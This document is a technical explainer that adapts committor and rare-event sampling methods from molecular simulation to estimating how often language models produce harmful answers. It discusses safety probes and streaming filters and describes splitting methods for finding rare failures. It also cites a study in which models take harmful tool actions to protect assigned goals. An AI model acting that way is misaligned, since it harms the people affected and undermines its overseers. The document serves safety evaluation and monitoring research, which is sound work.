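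For an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, the transcript may also be only a summary of the state. Two runs can have identical transcripts but work on different databases, so the same command can be harmless in one and destructive in the other. The state therefore has to include every part of the environment that can affect what happens next. Similarly, the text a user sees may omit the chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer. A researcher with access to that reasoning can count it as part of the prefix. Without access, the committor of the visible text is an average over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and restarting from the visible text is not the same as continuing the original run.

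### No returns and no equilibrium

The deeper differences from molecules arise because a prefix only grows. A simulated molecule revisits the same regions repeatedly, and the share of time it spends in each converges to the equilibrium distribution π(x). An answer passes through each of its prefixes exactly once, so there is no long-run share of time to define such a distribution.

Text also has no return to A. A molecule's attempt starts in A and returns there if it fails. An attempt in text starts at the prompt and, if it does not reach the target, ends in a finished safe answer. Each answer is a single attempt, so the reaction rate, the number of crossings per unit of time, has no direct counterpart. The probability of failure per answer replaces it, and a company could multiply that probability by the number of answers it serves to that prompt each day to get the expected number of failures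 per day.

This is consistent with *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), which proves that a language model has a unique equilibrium distribution if it keeps generating forever within a finite context window. Only finitely many windows are possible, so the process must eventually revisit some of them. The number of steps needed to approach equilibrium grows with the size of the window, and an answer that stops at its end token never reaches it.

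Transition path theory also uses the process run backward in time, which for text just removes the last token at each step. Helfmann and colleagues give the probability of stepping back from y to x as p(x) P(x,y) / p(y), where p is the probability of being in a state at the relevant time. If y is x plus one token, then p(y) = p(x) P(x,y), so the probability is 1. Every backward path leads to the prompt, so the backward committor q⁻ is 1 for every unfinished answer. The relation q⁻ = 1 − q therefore doesn't hold for text, as it does for reversible molecular models.

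Sagawa measures how irreversible a text is with another kind of backward process, in which the same network generates tokens in reverse order. With GPT-2, a syntactic artefact of the reversed order dominated the token-level result. Transition path theory requires a different backward process.

Finally, trajectories of text never merge. Two molecular trajectories with different histories can reach nearly the same configuration, and an estimate of the committor there applies to both. But two answers that begin "Sure, here is" and "Certainly, here is" remain in different states even if every later word is identical, so a direct estimate of q(x) can use only answers that pass through x.

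To share data between prefixes, a researcher has to decide which ones are similar enough, usually with the help of the model's internal activations. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers some evidence that this can work. Its experiments used questions with a fixed set of possible answers and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer as it generated text. Simple linear formulas recovered this preference well from compact summaries of the activations, both within each prompt format and when one formula had to cover several formats. However, the relevant directions in the activations shifted between formats, so a formula fitted to one format may not carry over to another. The preference also tracked the answer the model would eventually give, even when that answer was wrong. This is an advantage for estimating a committor, which concerns what will happen regardless of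 whether the answer is correct.

### What survives of transition path theory

The finite-time theory of Helfmann and colleagues requires neither equilibrium nor returns, and it allows A and B to change with time. They mention letting A count only at the start and B only at the last step. This fits text directly, with A as the prompt at time zero and B as the set of harmful answers at the length limit. Padding answers that end early with blanks, as Nazeri and colleagues do, gives all answers the same length.

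In this theory, the probability of being at x during a crossing is the backward committor times p(x) times q(x). For text the first factor is 1. Dividing by the total probability of failure gives

share of failures that pass through x = p(x) q(x) / q(prompt).

In the small tree, "Sure" begins 2% of all answers but 70% of the failures (0.02 × 0.35 / 0.01 = 0.70). "Sorry" begins 90% of all answers but only 18% of the failures. These shares of the failures are also the first-token probabilities in the process conditioned on failure.

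| Quantity | Molecule in equilibrium | Answer to a fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How common x is | π(x), a share of time | p(x), a product of token probabilities |
| Backward committor | 1 − q(x), if reversible | 1 |
| Crossings found at x | π(x) q⁻(x) q(x) | p(x) q(x) |
| Net flux from x to y | forward flux minus backward flux | p(y) q(y), with no backward flux |
| Frequency of the event | crossings per unit of time | q(prompt), failures per answer |

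Some of this is easier than in chemistry. Strand and colleagues had to solve a second large linear system to find the product π(x) q⁻(x) for their model of two genes. For text, the corresponding quantity is p(x), the product of the token probabilities.

The search for bottlenecks carries over less well to text. When a molecule's energy landscape has a mountain pass, crossings concentrate there. In a tree of text, all failures start from the same prompt and then branch, so the share of failures that pass through a prefix cannot rise as the prefix gets longer. A more useful quantity is q(x)/q(prompt), the factor by which reaching x multiplies the chance of failure. It is 35 for "Sure" and 0.2 for "Sorry".

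The committor also depends on how many tokens are left. A complete prefix includes its own length, so its committor is a single number for a fixed token limit. A summary of the prefix may omit the length, and the number of remaining tokens must then be added to the state. The token limit can change both the probability of failure and the most likely route to it, so a committor learned from long answers can misdirect a search for failures in short ones.

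### Exact probabilities and cheap restarts

Text has a practical advantage over molecules. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, one pass through the network gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so the researcher can compute p(x) and all importance weights exactly. A molecule moves through a continuum of configurations, and the probability of getting from one region to another over any useful length of time has to be estimated from simulations. Providers of closed models may not reveal token probabilities, and Kapoor and colleagues chose open models partly because their token probabilities are available. The probabilities must also match the settings in use, including the temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens.

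The other advantage is that restarting is easy. A prefix is a list of tokens, so a program can copy it and continue from there any number of times. The continuations will differ because each token is drawn at random. Dorman and colleagues use this in their sampling method, which repeatedly cuts an existing answer at some token and generates a new ending. A researcher can also start from a prefix that the model would almost never write.

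*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* uses both advantages. In one experiment in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model first chose between a harmful and a harmless option with a single token, then acted by calling one of two tools. The experimenters could also insert the choice token themselves. The harmful action followed an inserted harmful token about 98.1% of the time and an inserted harmless one about 3.4% of the time. If w is the model's own probability for the harmful token, the committor equation gives

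q(prompt) = 0.981w + 0.034(1 − w) = 0.034 + 0.947w.

The researcher can read w from the model's output probabilities and needs sampling only to estimate the other two numbers. The formula assumes those two are roughly the same in every situation tested. It also relies on the Markov property, since an inserted token has the same consequences as a sampled one only if the prefix is the complete state.

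### Tokens, turns and actions

The token is the natural time step because the exact probabilities are available for each next token. But an answer of 500 tokens has 500 steps, and most barely change the chance of failure. Liu and colleagues therefore compare partial answers only at checkpoints, which can be a fixed number of tokens apart. The sequence of prefixes at the checkpoints is still a Markov chain. A researcher could also place the checkpoints at the ends of sentences, where a judge has a complete thought to assess. With any step larger than a token, there are too many possible next states to list, so researchers have to estimate their probabilities by sampling.

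If the target is a finished answer, the committor of a prefix is the same for every step size. This no longer holds if an answer can enter the target and leave it again. Helfmann and colleagues warn that a chain observed only at intervals misses any visits to the target between observations. A judge who checks an answer only at the end of each paragraph could miss a harmful sentence that the model retracts two sentences later.

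In a conversation, the natural step may be a whole turn. The state is then the full transcript, and part of the randomness comes from the user, whose messages the researcher must script or generate with another model. The committor therefore depends on both the model and the user, so the same transcript would have a different value with a more persistent simulated user.

For agents, an action such as running a command is often the most useful step, because the harm lies in what the agent does. This choice also makes the state hardest to restore, since restarting an agent from the middle of a run requires restoring the files, the running programs and anything else the agent has changed. A sandbox that can save and reload snapshots makes this possible, but emails the agent has sent to real people can't be undone.

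### Defining the target

The simplest way to define the target is to judge the finished answer. Liu and colleagues score each complete answer and count it as a failure if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes failures rarer and changes the committor of every prefix. Because their method draws all its tokens from the original model, the same samples still give unbiased estimates under the new threshold.

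*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers targets with no natural score, such as a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. Such a target is easy to define, but because the event either happens or doesn't, the researcher needs a separate progress score for partial runs to guide the search.

Another option is to count a failure as soon as harmful content appears. Nazeri and colleagues require that once a prefix is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. The target is then absorbing, like B in the definition of the molecular committor, and generation can stop there. This suits content that does damage as soon as someone reads it, such as a dangerous recipe. It works less well when an answer quotes a fraudulent message in full and then explains how to recognise it, because a judge could reasonably flag the quotation on its own but approve the whole answer.

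The failure probability depends on whether a response counts as a failure once any harmful content appears or only if the finished answer is harmful. Suppose that in the small tree a judge already flags "Sure" + "," as harmful. Under the first definition, all of that prefix's probability of 0.010 counts, instead of only the 0.006 that ends in a harmful answer, so the failure probability rises from 0.010 to 0.014. With the same judge, a response is always at least as likely to be harmful at some point as at the end.

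Gross and colleagues use both kinds of target. Their gender test checks whether the text leans toward one gender at any point within the limit. Their copyright test starts from the first words of Nabokov's *Lolita* and measures how similar the text is to the original after exactly five more tokens. The probability of a similarity above 90 was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

### Defining the reference

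A refusal that the model can still reverse is not an end state, so it does not belong in the reference set. Stopping at the first "Sorry" would save nearly all the computing, because most answers to harmful requests are refusals, but it would miss some failures. In the small tree, 18% of the failures begin with "Sorry", so stopping there would give a failure probability of 0.0082 instead of 0.010.

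Reversals do less damage in a molecular simulation. When a trajectory falls back into A, one attempt ends, and another begins if it leaves A again. The statistics include both attempts. Each answer is a single attempt, so a program that stops generating at an apology misses any failure that would have followed. A safer way to save computation is to continue a random tenth of the refusals and give each ten times the weight. This keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it noisier. In a conversation, even a completed refusal is not final, since the user can ask again.

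The end token is a cleaner boundary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats this token as an absorbing symbol and the length of the answer as the random time at which it appears. The probabilities of all finite answers add up to 1 only if the model ends its answers with probability 1. Otherwise, some of the probability belongs to texts that never end.

In practice a length limit cuts those texts off, so a third outcome, unfinished, joins harmful and safe. The researcher can have the judge label the unfinished text, count it as safe, or report it separately. Counting it as safe is risky when the limit is short. Kapoor and colleagues, in their main setting, judge the text after only eight tokens, which is enough to tell whether the model has started to comply but not whether it will finish. An answer that apologises for eight tokens and then gives the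 harmful instructions would count as safe, and one that starts to comply and then breaks off could count as harmful.

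## Estimating the probability of failure from a partial answer

Fixing the model, its settings, the judge and the end states gives every prefix a definite committor. Methods for estimating it differ mainly in the access they need and the kinds of error they produce.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per prefix | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | A way to make the model continue a chosen text | Several complete continuations | Chance: small values read as zero |
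| Text classifier | The text only | One pass through a second model | Training on other models' answers |
| Probe on activations | The model's internal activations | Almost nothing | Training labels that reward the wrong thing |
| Consistency regression | Next tokens, and usually activations | Almost nothing after training | Errors that spread between prefixes |

### Rollouts from the prefix

The direct method, which chemists also use, is to generate m continuations from the prefix with the unmodified model and take the share that the judge marks as failures. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/m).

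With eight rollouts, the estimate can only be 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on. If the true committor is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18. If it is 10^-4, all eight continuations are safe 99.92% of the time, and the estimate is zero. In the remaining cases it is at least 0.125, more than a thousand times too high. Eight safe continuations are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any committor up to 0.31. Eight rollouts are enough to distinguish a prefix at 0.1 from one at 0.9, but not one at 10^-6 from one at 10^-4, which a search for rare failures has to do at the start. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the judge's errors. If the judge flags one safe answer in 100, the estimate averages about 0.01 even when the true committor is close to zero.

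Developers of safety filters have used rollouts to make training labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that marks each token as safe, unsafe or controversial while the model is still writing. Most openly available filters judge only finished answers, which is too late to interrupt them. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival filter from Ant Group's security lab, Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers generated several rollouts from each token prefix, calculated the proportion that turned unsafe, and had a language model verify the result. Coarse estimates are good enough here because the labels only have to locate where an answer turns unsafe.

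Even coarse labels take a lot of compute. An answer of 500 tokens has about 500 prefixes. With eight rollouts from each prefix and 250 tokens left to write on average, labelling a single answer means generating a million tokens and judging 4,000 completions.

### Probes trained on outcomes

An approach that takes less compute is to train a function that predicts the outcome from the prefix. A linear probe takes the activations the model has already computed at the latest token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this sum z, called the logit, into a probability.

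The training data can be ordinary answers from the model, with every prefix labelled by how its answer ended. Suppose answers that pass through a certain prefix fail with probability q, and the probe gives it the probability s. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then on average

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = q. Training on outcomes thus pushes the probe toward the committor, even though each label is only 0 or 1. It works because the probe pools many similar prefixes, so that one outcome for each is enough. A 500-token answer supplies about 500 labelled prefixes without any extra generation, although they all share the same outcome and so carry much less information than 500 separate answers.

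Running a probe takes very little computation and time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the paper's calculations, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while passing the token through a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. In Ant Group's tests, SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the time per token.

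The argument for s = q assumes that the training answers come from the model under study, at its normal settings. Filters are seldom trained this way, because their developers want examples of every kind of harm. SingProbe's training data, for example, combine public datasets with synthetic examples and balance safe and unsafe cases across the main risk categories. A probe trained on such data learns how often similar texts in the data are harmful, which can be far from how often the model under study would go on to write something harmful.

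Models can differ greatly in which prompts they fail on. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer the same 6,000 prompts. For 509 of the prompts, at least one model gave a harmful answer. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these, and all seven failed on only 18. A committor learned from one model's answers may therefore be badly wrong for another.

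### Detecting harm and predicting it

SingProbe and Constitutional Classifiers++ both depart from plain cross-entropy because their purpose is to stop an answer when harm appears. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two answers that share a harmless beginning, after which only one turns harmful. Plain cross-entropy would push the probe's output toward 0.5 throughout the shared part. That value is right for an estimate of the committor but wrong for a filter, because an alarm on the harmless shared text would block the good answer too.

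Their loss removes this effect in two steps. During training, the program first averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. It then computes the cross-entropy at each position t and weights it by

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄(s)/τ),

where z̄ is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Positions that the probe already considers harmful count most.

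For example, two answers with two positions each might share a harmless beginning with a logit of −2. One has a harmful ending with a logit of 3, so its beginning gets only 0.7% of the weight and the label "harmful" barely affects the prediction there. The other has a harmless ending with a logit of −2, so its beginning gets 50% of the weight, which pushes the prediction toward "harmless". With these weights held fixed, the loss for the shared beginning is lowest at a predicted probability of harm of about 1.3%, although half of the answers that start this way turn harmful.

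SingProbe uses a milder version because Ant Group's researchers were concerned that the weighting would amplify whichever tokens happened to score high early in training, when the scores are mostly noise. Their weights are proportional to exp(βp(t)/T), where p(t) is the predicted probability of harm and T is a fixed temperature. β stays near zero while the predictions are similar, which gives every token nearly the same weight, and rises to at most 1 as they spread out. Since p(t) lies between 0 and 1, no token can outweigh another in the same answer by more than a factor of exp(1/T). The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes the same aim, which is to keep the label of a harmful answer from pushing every earlier prefix toward the risky class.

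A detector that perfectly identifies harm already present can still be useless for guiding the search. In the ten-step walk, it would output 0 at every position from 0 to 9 and 1 at position 10, so it would give the same score to a walker at 1 and a walker at 9, who succeeds about half the time. A detector may also give a high score when the committor is low. If the target is a harmful finished answer, this can happen with a text that quotes a scam only to warn against it.

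Benchmarks for filters reward detecting harm once it has begun. Ant Group's benchmark, SingStreamBench, marks the sentence where each unsafe answer first becomes unsafe and counts every earlier token as safe. Probes are scored by the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe token ranks above a randomly chosen safe one. Averaged over this and two related test sets, a probe with plain cross-entropy scored 0.923, while SingProbe and a reproduction of the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss both scored 0.948. A good forecaster would lose points here because its output should rise before the harm begins, so the lower result for plain cross-entropy doesn't mean that it estimates the committor less well.

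In a test closer to prediction, Mishra and colleagues trained five text classifiers on complete answers and then tested them on only the beginnings, with labels that still described the whole answer. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare classes because it reflects how well a classifier finds the harmful answers without raising many false alarms. With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on the full answer. For four of the five, most of the gain from reading the answer came from the first 10%.

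Some of this must be detection too. Ant Group's researchers observe that most unsafe answers in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, which means many will already be harmful within the first third. The classifiers can also infer a good deal from the prompt. Four of them scored between 0.38 and 0.51 before reading any of the answer, when random guessing would have scored about 0.04.

### What SingProbe's scores predict

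Ant Group's researchers also tested directly whether a probe trained as a detector can predict failure. They collected 500 pairs of a query and the beginning of an answer that annotators had marked as safe, 350 from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. They recorded SingProbe's score at the last safe token, then had the model, Ling-3.0-flash, write eight continuations of each beginning. A separate classifier judged the continuations.

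Overall, 12% of the continuations were unsafe. When the researchers grouped the pairs by score, the unsafe rate rose with each group, from about 2% in the lowest to 8%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 43% in the top five. Eight rollouts are too few to estimate the rate precisely for any one prefix, but the noise largely averages out over a group.

SingProbe's score therefore carries information about harm that hasn't appeared yet. Some of that information may come from the queries. A probe that only detected dangerous questions would give higher scores to the pairs from unsafe examples, and those probably end badly more often. The experiment pools all the queries, so it can't separate this effect from information in the answer itself. It also covers only fairly common failures. A risk of 2% is high compared with the one-in-a-million risk that would make a search necessary.

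In a second test, the researchers used a much narrower set of 16 safe prefixes, each of which had led to three to five unsafe continuations out of eight. They sampled 24 different next chunks of 64 tokens for each prefix, which gave 384 branches, and generated eight more continuations from each branch, 3,072 in all. They then discarded the branches with the highest scores and measured how often the remaining ones led to unsafe continuations.

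| Branches discarded | Random choice | Highest SingProbe score | Highest observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | about 0.76 | about 0.22 | close to 0 |

When half the branches were discarded, the probe did as well as a choice based on the outcomes themselves. Subtraction shows that about 99% of the continuations from the discarded half were unsafe, so those branches were almost certain to fail. Many may already have turned harmful within their 64 tokens, in which case the probe was detecting existing harm, as it usually does. The probe ranked the remaining branches less well, and they are a harder test because their outcomes were less settled. The results in the last column look somewhat better than they should, because the same eight continuations were used to choose the branches and to measure the result.

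The committor equation provides a check on the numbers. If the chunks are an ordinary sample, the average committor of the branches must equal that of the beginnings they came from. The beginnings had unsafe rates between 38% and 63%, but the branches averaged 76%. One possible reason is that the chunks had to differ from one another. If refusals tend to open with the same words, removing duplicates mostly removes refusals. The ranking result doesn't depend on this, but the unsafe rates in the table may not describe the model's ordinary behaviour.

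A search for failures would keep and copy the high-scoring branches that a filter would discard. It also needs the ranking to be good among low scores, where almost all its branches start.

### Making neighbouring prefixes agree

Training on outcomes treats each prefix separately. The committor equation adds the constraint that the value at a prefix must be the average of the values at its one-token extensions. Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, uses this constraint by generating one token v after the prefix x and moving its estimate q̂(x) toward its current estimate q̂(xv). At the end of the answer, it uses the judge's verdict in place of q̂(xv).

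Using known committors as labels reduces noise. In the small token tree of the previous section, the prompt has a committor of 0.01, so a label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.0099. If the committors after the first token (0.002, 0.015 and 0.35) are already known, using them as labels lowers the variance to 0.0024, and the same precision takes about a quarter as many samples.

The constraint cannot replace outcomes altogether, because an estimate that gives every unfinished prefix the same value also satisfies it everywhere except at the last step. Information about outcomes enters at the ends of answers and has to move back one token at a time, along with any errors in the estimates.

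Lucente and colleagues measured how much consistency can reduce the simulation needed to estimate the committor. They tested this on the Charney–DeVore model, a simplified six-variable model of the atmosphere. It has two long-lived states, one with a strong eastward jet and one in which the flow meanders around a blockage, and it switches between them about once every 1,000 time units. They simulated it until it had switched a given number of times, then estimated the committor from that record in two ways.

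The direct way labels each recorded state with 1 or 0 according to which end state came next. The other, which they call the analogue method, uses consistency:

1. For each recorded state, find the 150 most similar states in the record.
2. Assume that the system could have moved from this state to whatever followed any of those 150, each with probability 1/150.
3. Solve the committor equation exactly for the resulting Markov chain.

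The second step links separate stretches of the record, so a state whose own trajectory went back to A can still get a high value if similar states went on to B.

The direct method's error, measured as the average squared difference from the true committor, fell steadily as the record grew. The analogue method's error fell faster and levelled off after about five transitions, at roughly a tenth of the direct method's. In the simpler model with three wells, the analogue method's error was a half to a third of the direct method's once the record contained at least four transitions. With only two or three, the methods did about equally well, and the direct method was more stable. One transition was not enough for either method, because the system has two routes and a single transition follows only one of them.

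### The circularity objection

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the full version of an objection that applies to all the learned methods. The committor would be a perfect score, but its value at the empty prefix, before the model has written anything, is the failure probability the researcher wants to know, so computing the committor includes solving the original problem.

Learning the committor from ordinary answers doesn't avoid this problem. If a failure has probability p, only about one in every 1/p rollouts is a positive example, and by the time there are 100 to train on, direct sampling has already estimated p to within 10%. Methods that learn twist functions, which are approximate committors, have the same shortage of examples.

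The objection is correct about exact committors and about training on ordinary answers alone. It is weaker when a rough committor only has to guide the sampling, or when the training data comes from somewhere other than ordinary answers.

### Ranking and calibration

An estimator is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the prefixes it scores at 0.2 end in failure. It ranks well if prefixes with higher scores have higher committors. Adaptive splitting needs only the ranking, and its estimate of the failure probability is right on average even when the ranking is poor. The simplest reply to the circularity objection is therefore that the estimator guiding the search doesn't have to give correct probabilities.

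Calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In the Charney–DeVore model, the first variable separates the two end states best. Lucente and colleagues plotted the committors of many states against it and found that in the middle of its range most values fell into two groups, one low and one high. A score that gave each state the average committor for its value of the first variable would be perfectly calibrated, but in that middle range it would give the same score to states with very different committors. A prediction based only on the prompt has the same defect, because it gives one value to all answers to that prompt.

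It is also easy to be misled about how good an estimate is. Lucente and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average of (q̂ − Y)², where Y is 1 if the trajectory reached B and 0 if it didn't. For a single state its expected value is

q(1 − q) + (q̂ − q)².

The first term comes from chance alone and is the same for every estimate, so a lower score means a smaller error. The researcher can calculate the score without knowing q. But for very rare failures, an estimate that is always zero has a Brier score equal to the failure probability. At p = 10^-6 that score looks almost perfect, even though the estimate gives every prefix the same value and so cannot rank them. A useful test needs many prefixes with substantial committors, which ordinary sampling does not supply.

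Training on extra failures distorts calibration, but the distortion is sometimes easy to correct. Only 3.66% of the answers in the collection of Mishra and colleagues are harmful, and some of their training sets raise the share to 20% by repeating harmful examples or dropping harmless ones. If only the proportion changed, the researcher can multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the old odds to the new, about 0.15, so a prediction of 50% becomes 13%. The rarer the failures, the larger the correction. If the true failure rate is one in a million and half of the training examples are failures, a prediction of 99.9% corresponds to a committor of about 0.1%. The correction is not valid if the added failures differ from the ones the model would produce itself.

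The ranking has to hold at very small values, where numerical precision also matters. *Everything everywhere all at once* (Trizio, Kang and Parrinello, 2025) found the committor impractical for steering molecular simulations because it is almost flat near A and B and changes abruptly between them. The paper instead uses the network's output before the final sigmoid-like function. For an ordinary sigmoid, this output is the logit. Committors of 10^-6 and 10^-4 differ by only about 0.0001, but their logits are −13.8 and −9.2. Ideal splitting works equally well with either scale, because both give the same order, but a method that steers by the size of the differences can use the logit.

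### How molecular methods get started

Chemists avoid the shortage of crossings by changing how they generate the training data. Li and colleagues simulated alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms, at 300 kelvin for ten million steps and saw no transition from A to B. They then simulated it at 800 kelvin, where it crosses much more easily, and corrected for the higher temperature by weighting each sampled configuration in proportion to exp(−(β − β′)V), where V is the configuration's energy and β and β′ are the inverse temperatures for 300 and 800 kelvin. They also generated data with metadynamics, which gradually raises the energy of configurations the molecule has already visited until it crosses the barrier.

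For a molecule in equilibrium, the committor has the smallest average squared gradient among functions that equal 0 in A and 1 in B. Their network minimises that average over the sampled configurations, so it needs configurations from the region between A and B but no record of which end state each one reached. In a ten-dimensional test problem, the typical error at the transition state fell from 0.061 to 0.026 as the high-temperature data grew from 100,000 to 400,000 points. Sampling with metadynamics gave similar accuracy with about a tenth as many points. For alanine dipeptide, they picked 100 configurations where the network predicted a committor of one half and started 200 trajectories from each. The measured committors clustered around one half. These checks provide little evidence about accuracy for very small committors, which matter most at the beginning of a search.

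Trizio and colleagues alternate between learning and sampling. Their first network does little more than distinguish A from B, and it is trained on simulations that stay in one state or the other. They use it to add two artificial forces to the simulation. One pushes the molecule out of the valleys, and the other pulls it toward places where the estimated committor changes quickly. The new data improve the network, and the cycle repeats. For alanine dipeptide, three rounds were enough to get a good estimate. In a test with two separate routes from A to B, the simulations used both routes from the first round, although the program started with information about only the two end states.

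The same group applied the method to the folding of chignolin, a very small protein, in water. Simulations of one microsecond each gave a folding energy that agreed well with a 106-microsecond reference run without added forces. Their earlier work had described the protein by 45 distances along its backbone. Using 210 distances that included the side chains lowered the quantity the network minimises from about 19 to about 2.2 on the same data. The true committor has the lowest possible value, so this drop suggests a much better estimate, even when the right answer is unknown.

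*Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulation in this loop with a generative model. After each round of training, the model learns to produce configurations where the estimated committor changes fastest, weighted by how likely they are at the given temperature. Some of these configurations replace older training points. For complex molecules, generating atomic coordinates directly can produce physically impossible shapes, so the model generates a compressed description instead, which a second network turns back into coordinates.

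### Which remedies work for text

The most useful idea from chemistry is to start near the target, B, which chemists can recognize before they have seen a crossing. A researcher can do the same by obtaining harmful answers from a less careful model, cutting them off at various points, and letting the model under study continue them. The committor of a prefix depends only on what follows it, so the prefix may come from any source and needs no correcting weight, provided the unmodified model writes the continuation.

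This removes the need for 1/p rollouts per positive example. In the small tree, the model fails in 1% of all answers to the prompt but in 60% of those that begin with "Sure,", so eight rollouts from that prefix will almost always include a failure. Training can begin with late prefixes, where both outcomes are common, and work back toward the prompt, using the estimates at later prefixes as labels for earlier ones. We still have to estimate how likely the model is to reach these prefixes by itself, because a prefix with a committor of 0.9 contributes almost nothing to the failure probability if the model almost never writes it.

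Raising the temperature in a molecular simulation also has a counterpart in language models, where a higher sampling temperature makes unusual openings more common. The researcher can generate the prefix at a high temperature and the continuation at the normal one. The physical method reweights each configuration by a single factor that depends on its energy, but reweighting a prefix sampled at a high temperature would take a product of one ratio per token, and these products vary widely between prefixes when the prefixes are long. Learning the committor doesn't require this reweighting. However, a high temperature can also produce incoherent text, for which the committor is of little interest.

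Sampling where the committor changes fastest carries over with a different formula. Text has no gradient, because there is nothing between one token and the next. A researcher can instead use the spread of the estimate over the possible next tokens,

Σ_v p(v | x) [q̂(xv) − q̂(x)]²,

and start more rollouts from prefixes where it is large. The sum can leave out very unlikely tokens as long as none of them has a high committor. The generator of impossible molecules has no real equivalent here, because the language model itself can write plausible prefixes.

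The minimum-gradient method does not work for language models because it relies on the molecule's motion looking the same forward and backward in time, and language models generate text only forward. Suppose a prompt leads to a prefix x with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe answer, and x leads to failure half the time. The committors are 0.5 at x and 0.05 at the prompt. Minimising the average squared change in the estimated committor per token gives 0.26 and 0.026, because this loss pulls the estimate at x toward the low estimate at the prompt as well as toward the outcomes that follow. Consistency regression avoids this by treating the later estimate as fixed and adjusting only the earlier one.

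The analogue method could work if prefixes with similar activations have similar committors. Lucente and colleagues tested it with two and six variables and hope it also works in higher dimensions, where the choice of neighbours and time step would need more study. A single layer of a large language model has thousands of activations, and the nearest prefix in a dataset may not be close enough to be useful. A probe offers another way to pool prefixes, by learning which directions in the activations matter for the outcome.

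None of these remedies ensures that the training data include every route to failure. A language model may fail through role play, through a translation, or by starting to refuse and then complying. A committor learned from one of these routes may assign the others a probability of failure close to zero.

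## Splitting promising partial answers

An estimate of the committor can be far too high or low and still identify the partial answers worth continuing more often. Liu and colleagues rely on this to find rare failures with weighted ensemble, a splitting method from molecular simulation. The unmodified model writes every token, and the program only chooses which partial answers to continue and how many times. Adaptive multilevel splitting drops whichever trajectory has made the least progress, whereas weighted ensemble pauses all the partial answers after the same number of tokens and compares them there. This suits language models because they run most efficiently when they extend many texts in parallel.

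Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced the method in 1996 to simulate a small molecule binding to a receptor. They wanted to keep some of the simulated molecules near the receptor without distorting the binding rate, according to *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2008). Copying and dropping weighted trajectories is an older idea, which *Weighted ensemble* (Aristoff, Copperman and colleagues, 2022) traces to John von Neumann. Huber and Kim added the step of sorting the trajectories into bins and copying or dropping only within each bin. Chemists still use the method. *Weighted Ensemble Simulations Reveal Novel Conformations and Modulator Effects* (Lynch, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the protein shell of the hepatitis B virus.

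### One round by hand

For a fixed prompt, the procedure of Liu and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each one to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the resulting prefixes into bins, so that prefixes with similar chances of failure end up together as far as possible.
4. Divide N places among the occupied bins, with at least one place for each. Liu and colleagues give every bin about the same number.
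5. Fill the places in each bin by drawing from the prefixes already in it, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each copy an equal share of the bin's total weight.
6. Return to step 2 until the answers are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that the judge marks as harmful.

As a made-up example, suppose eight prefixes reach a checkpoint. Six refuse, each with a committor of 0.001. One hedges, with weight 0.03 and committor 0.1, and one complies, with weight 0.01 and committor 0.5. The weights differ because of earlier rounds.

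| Bin | Weights before | Total weight | Places | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0.30, 0.30, 0.16, 0.16, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.96 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Not refusing | 0.03 (hedging), 0.01 (complying) | 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 |

In the second bin, each copy comes from the hedging prefix with probability 3/4 and from the complying prefix with probability 1/4. The most likely result is three hedging copies and one complying copy, but there is a 32% chance that the complying prefix, the most dangerous of the eight, gets no copies. The model then continues all eight copies separately, so half of the computation goes to prefixes that held only 4% of the weight.

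### Why the bins cannot bias the estimate

At any moment, the eight prefixes represent a total failure probability equal to the sum of each prefix's weight times its committor. Before copying, this sum is 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00896. Neither generating text nor copying changes it on average.

Generating text leaves the expected weighted sum of committors unchanged because, by the committor equation, the average committor after a few more tokens equals the committor before them. Copying also leaves it unchanged. Take a prefix of weight w in a bin with total weight W and n places. On average, the program makes n × w/W copies of it, each with weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is w. The sum starts as the committor of the prompt and ends as the estimate, so the estimate is right on average.

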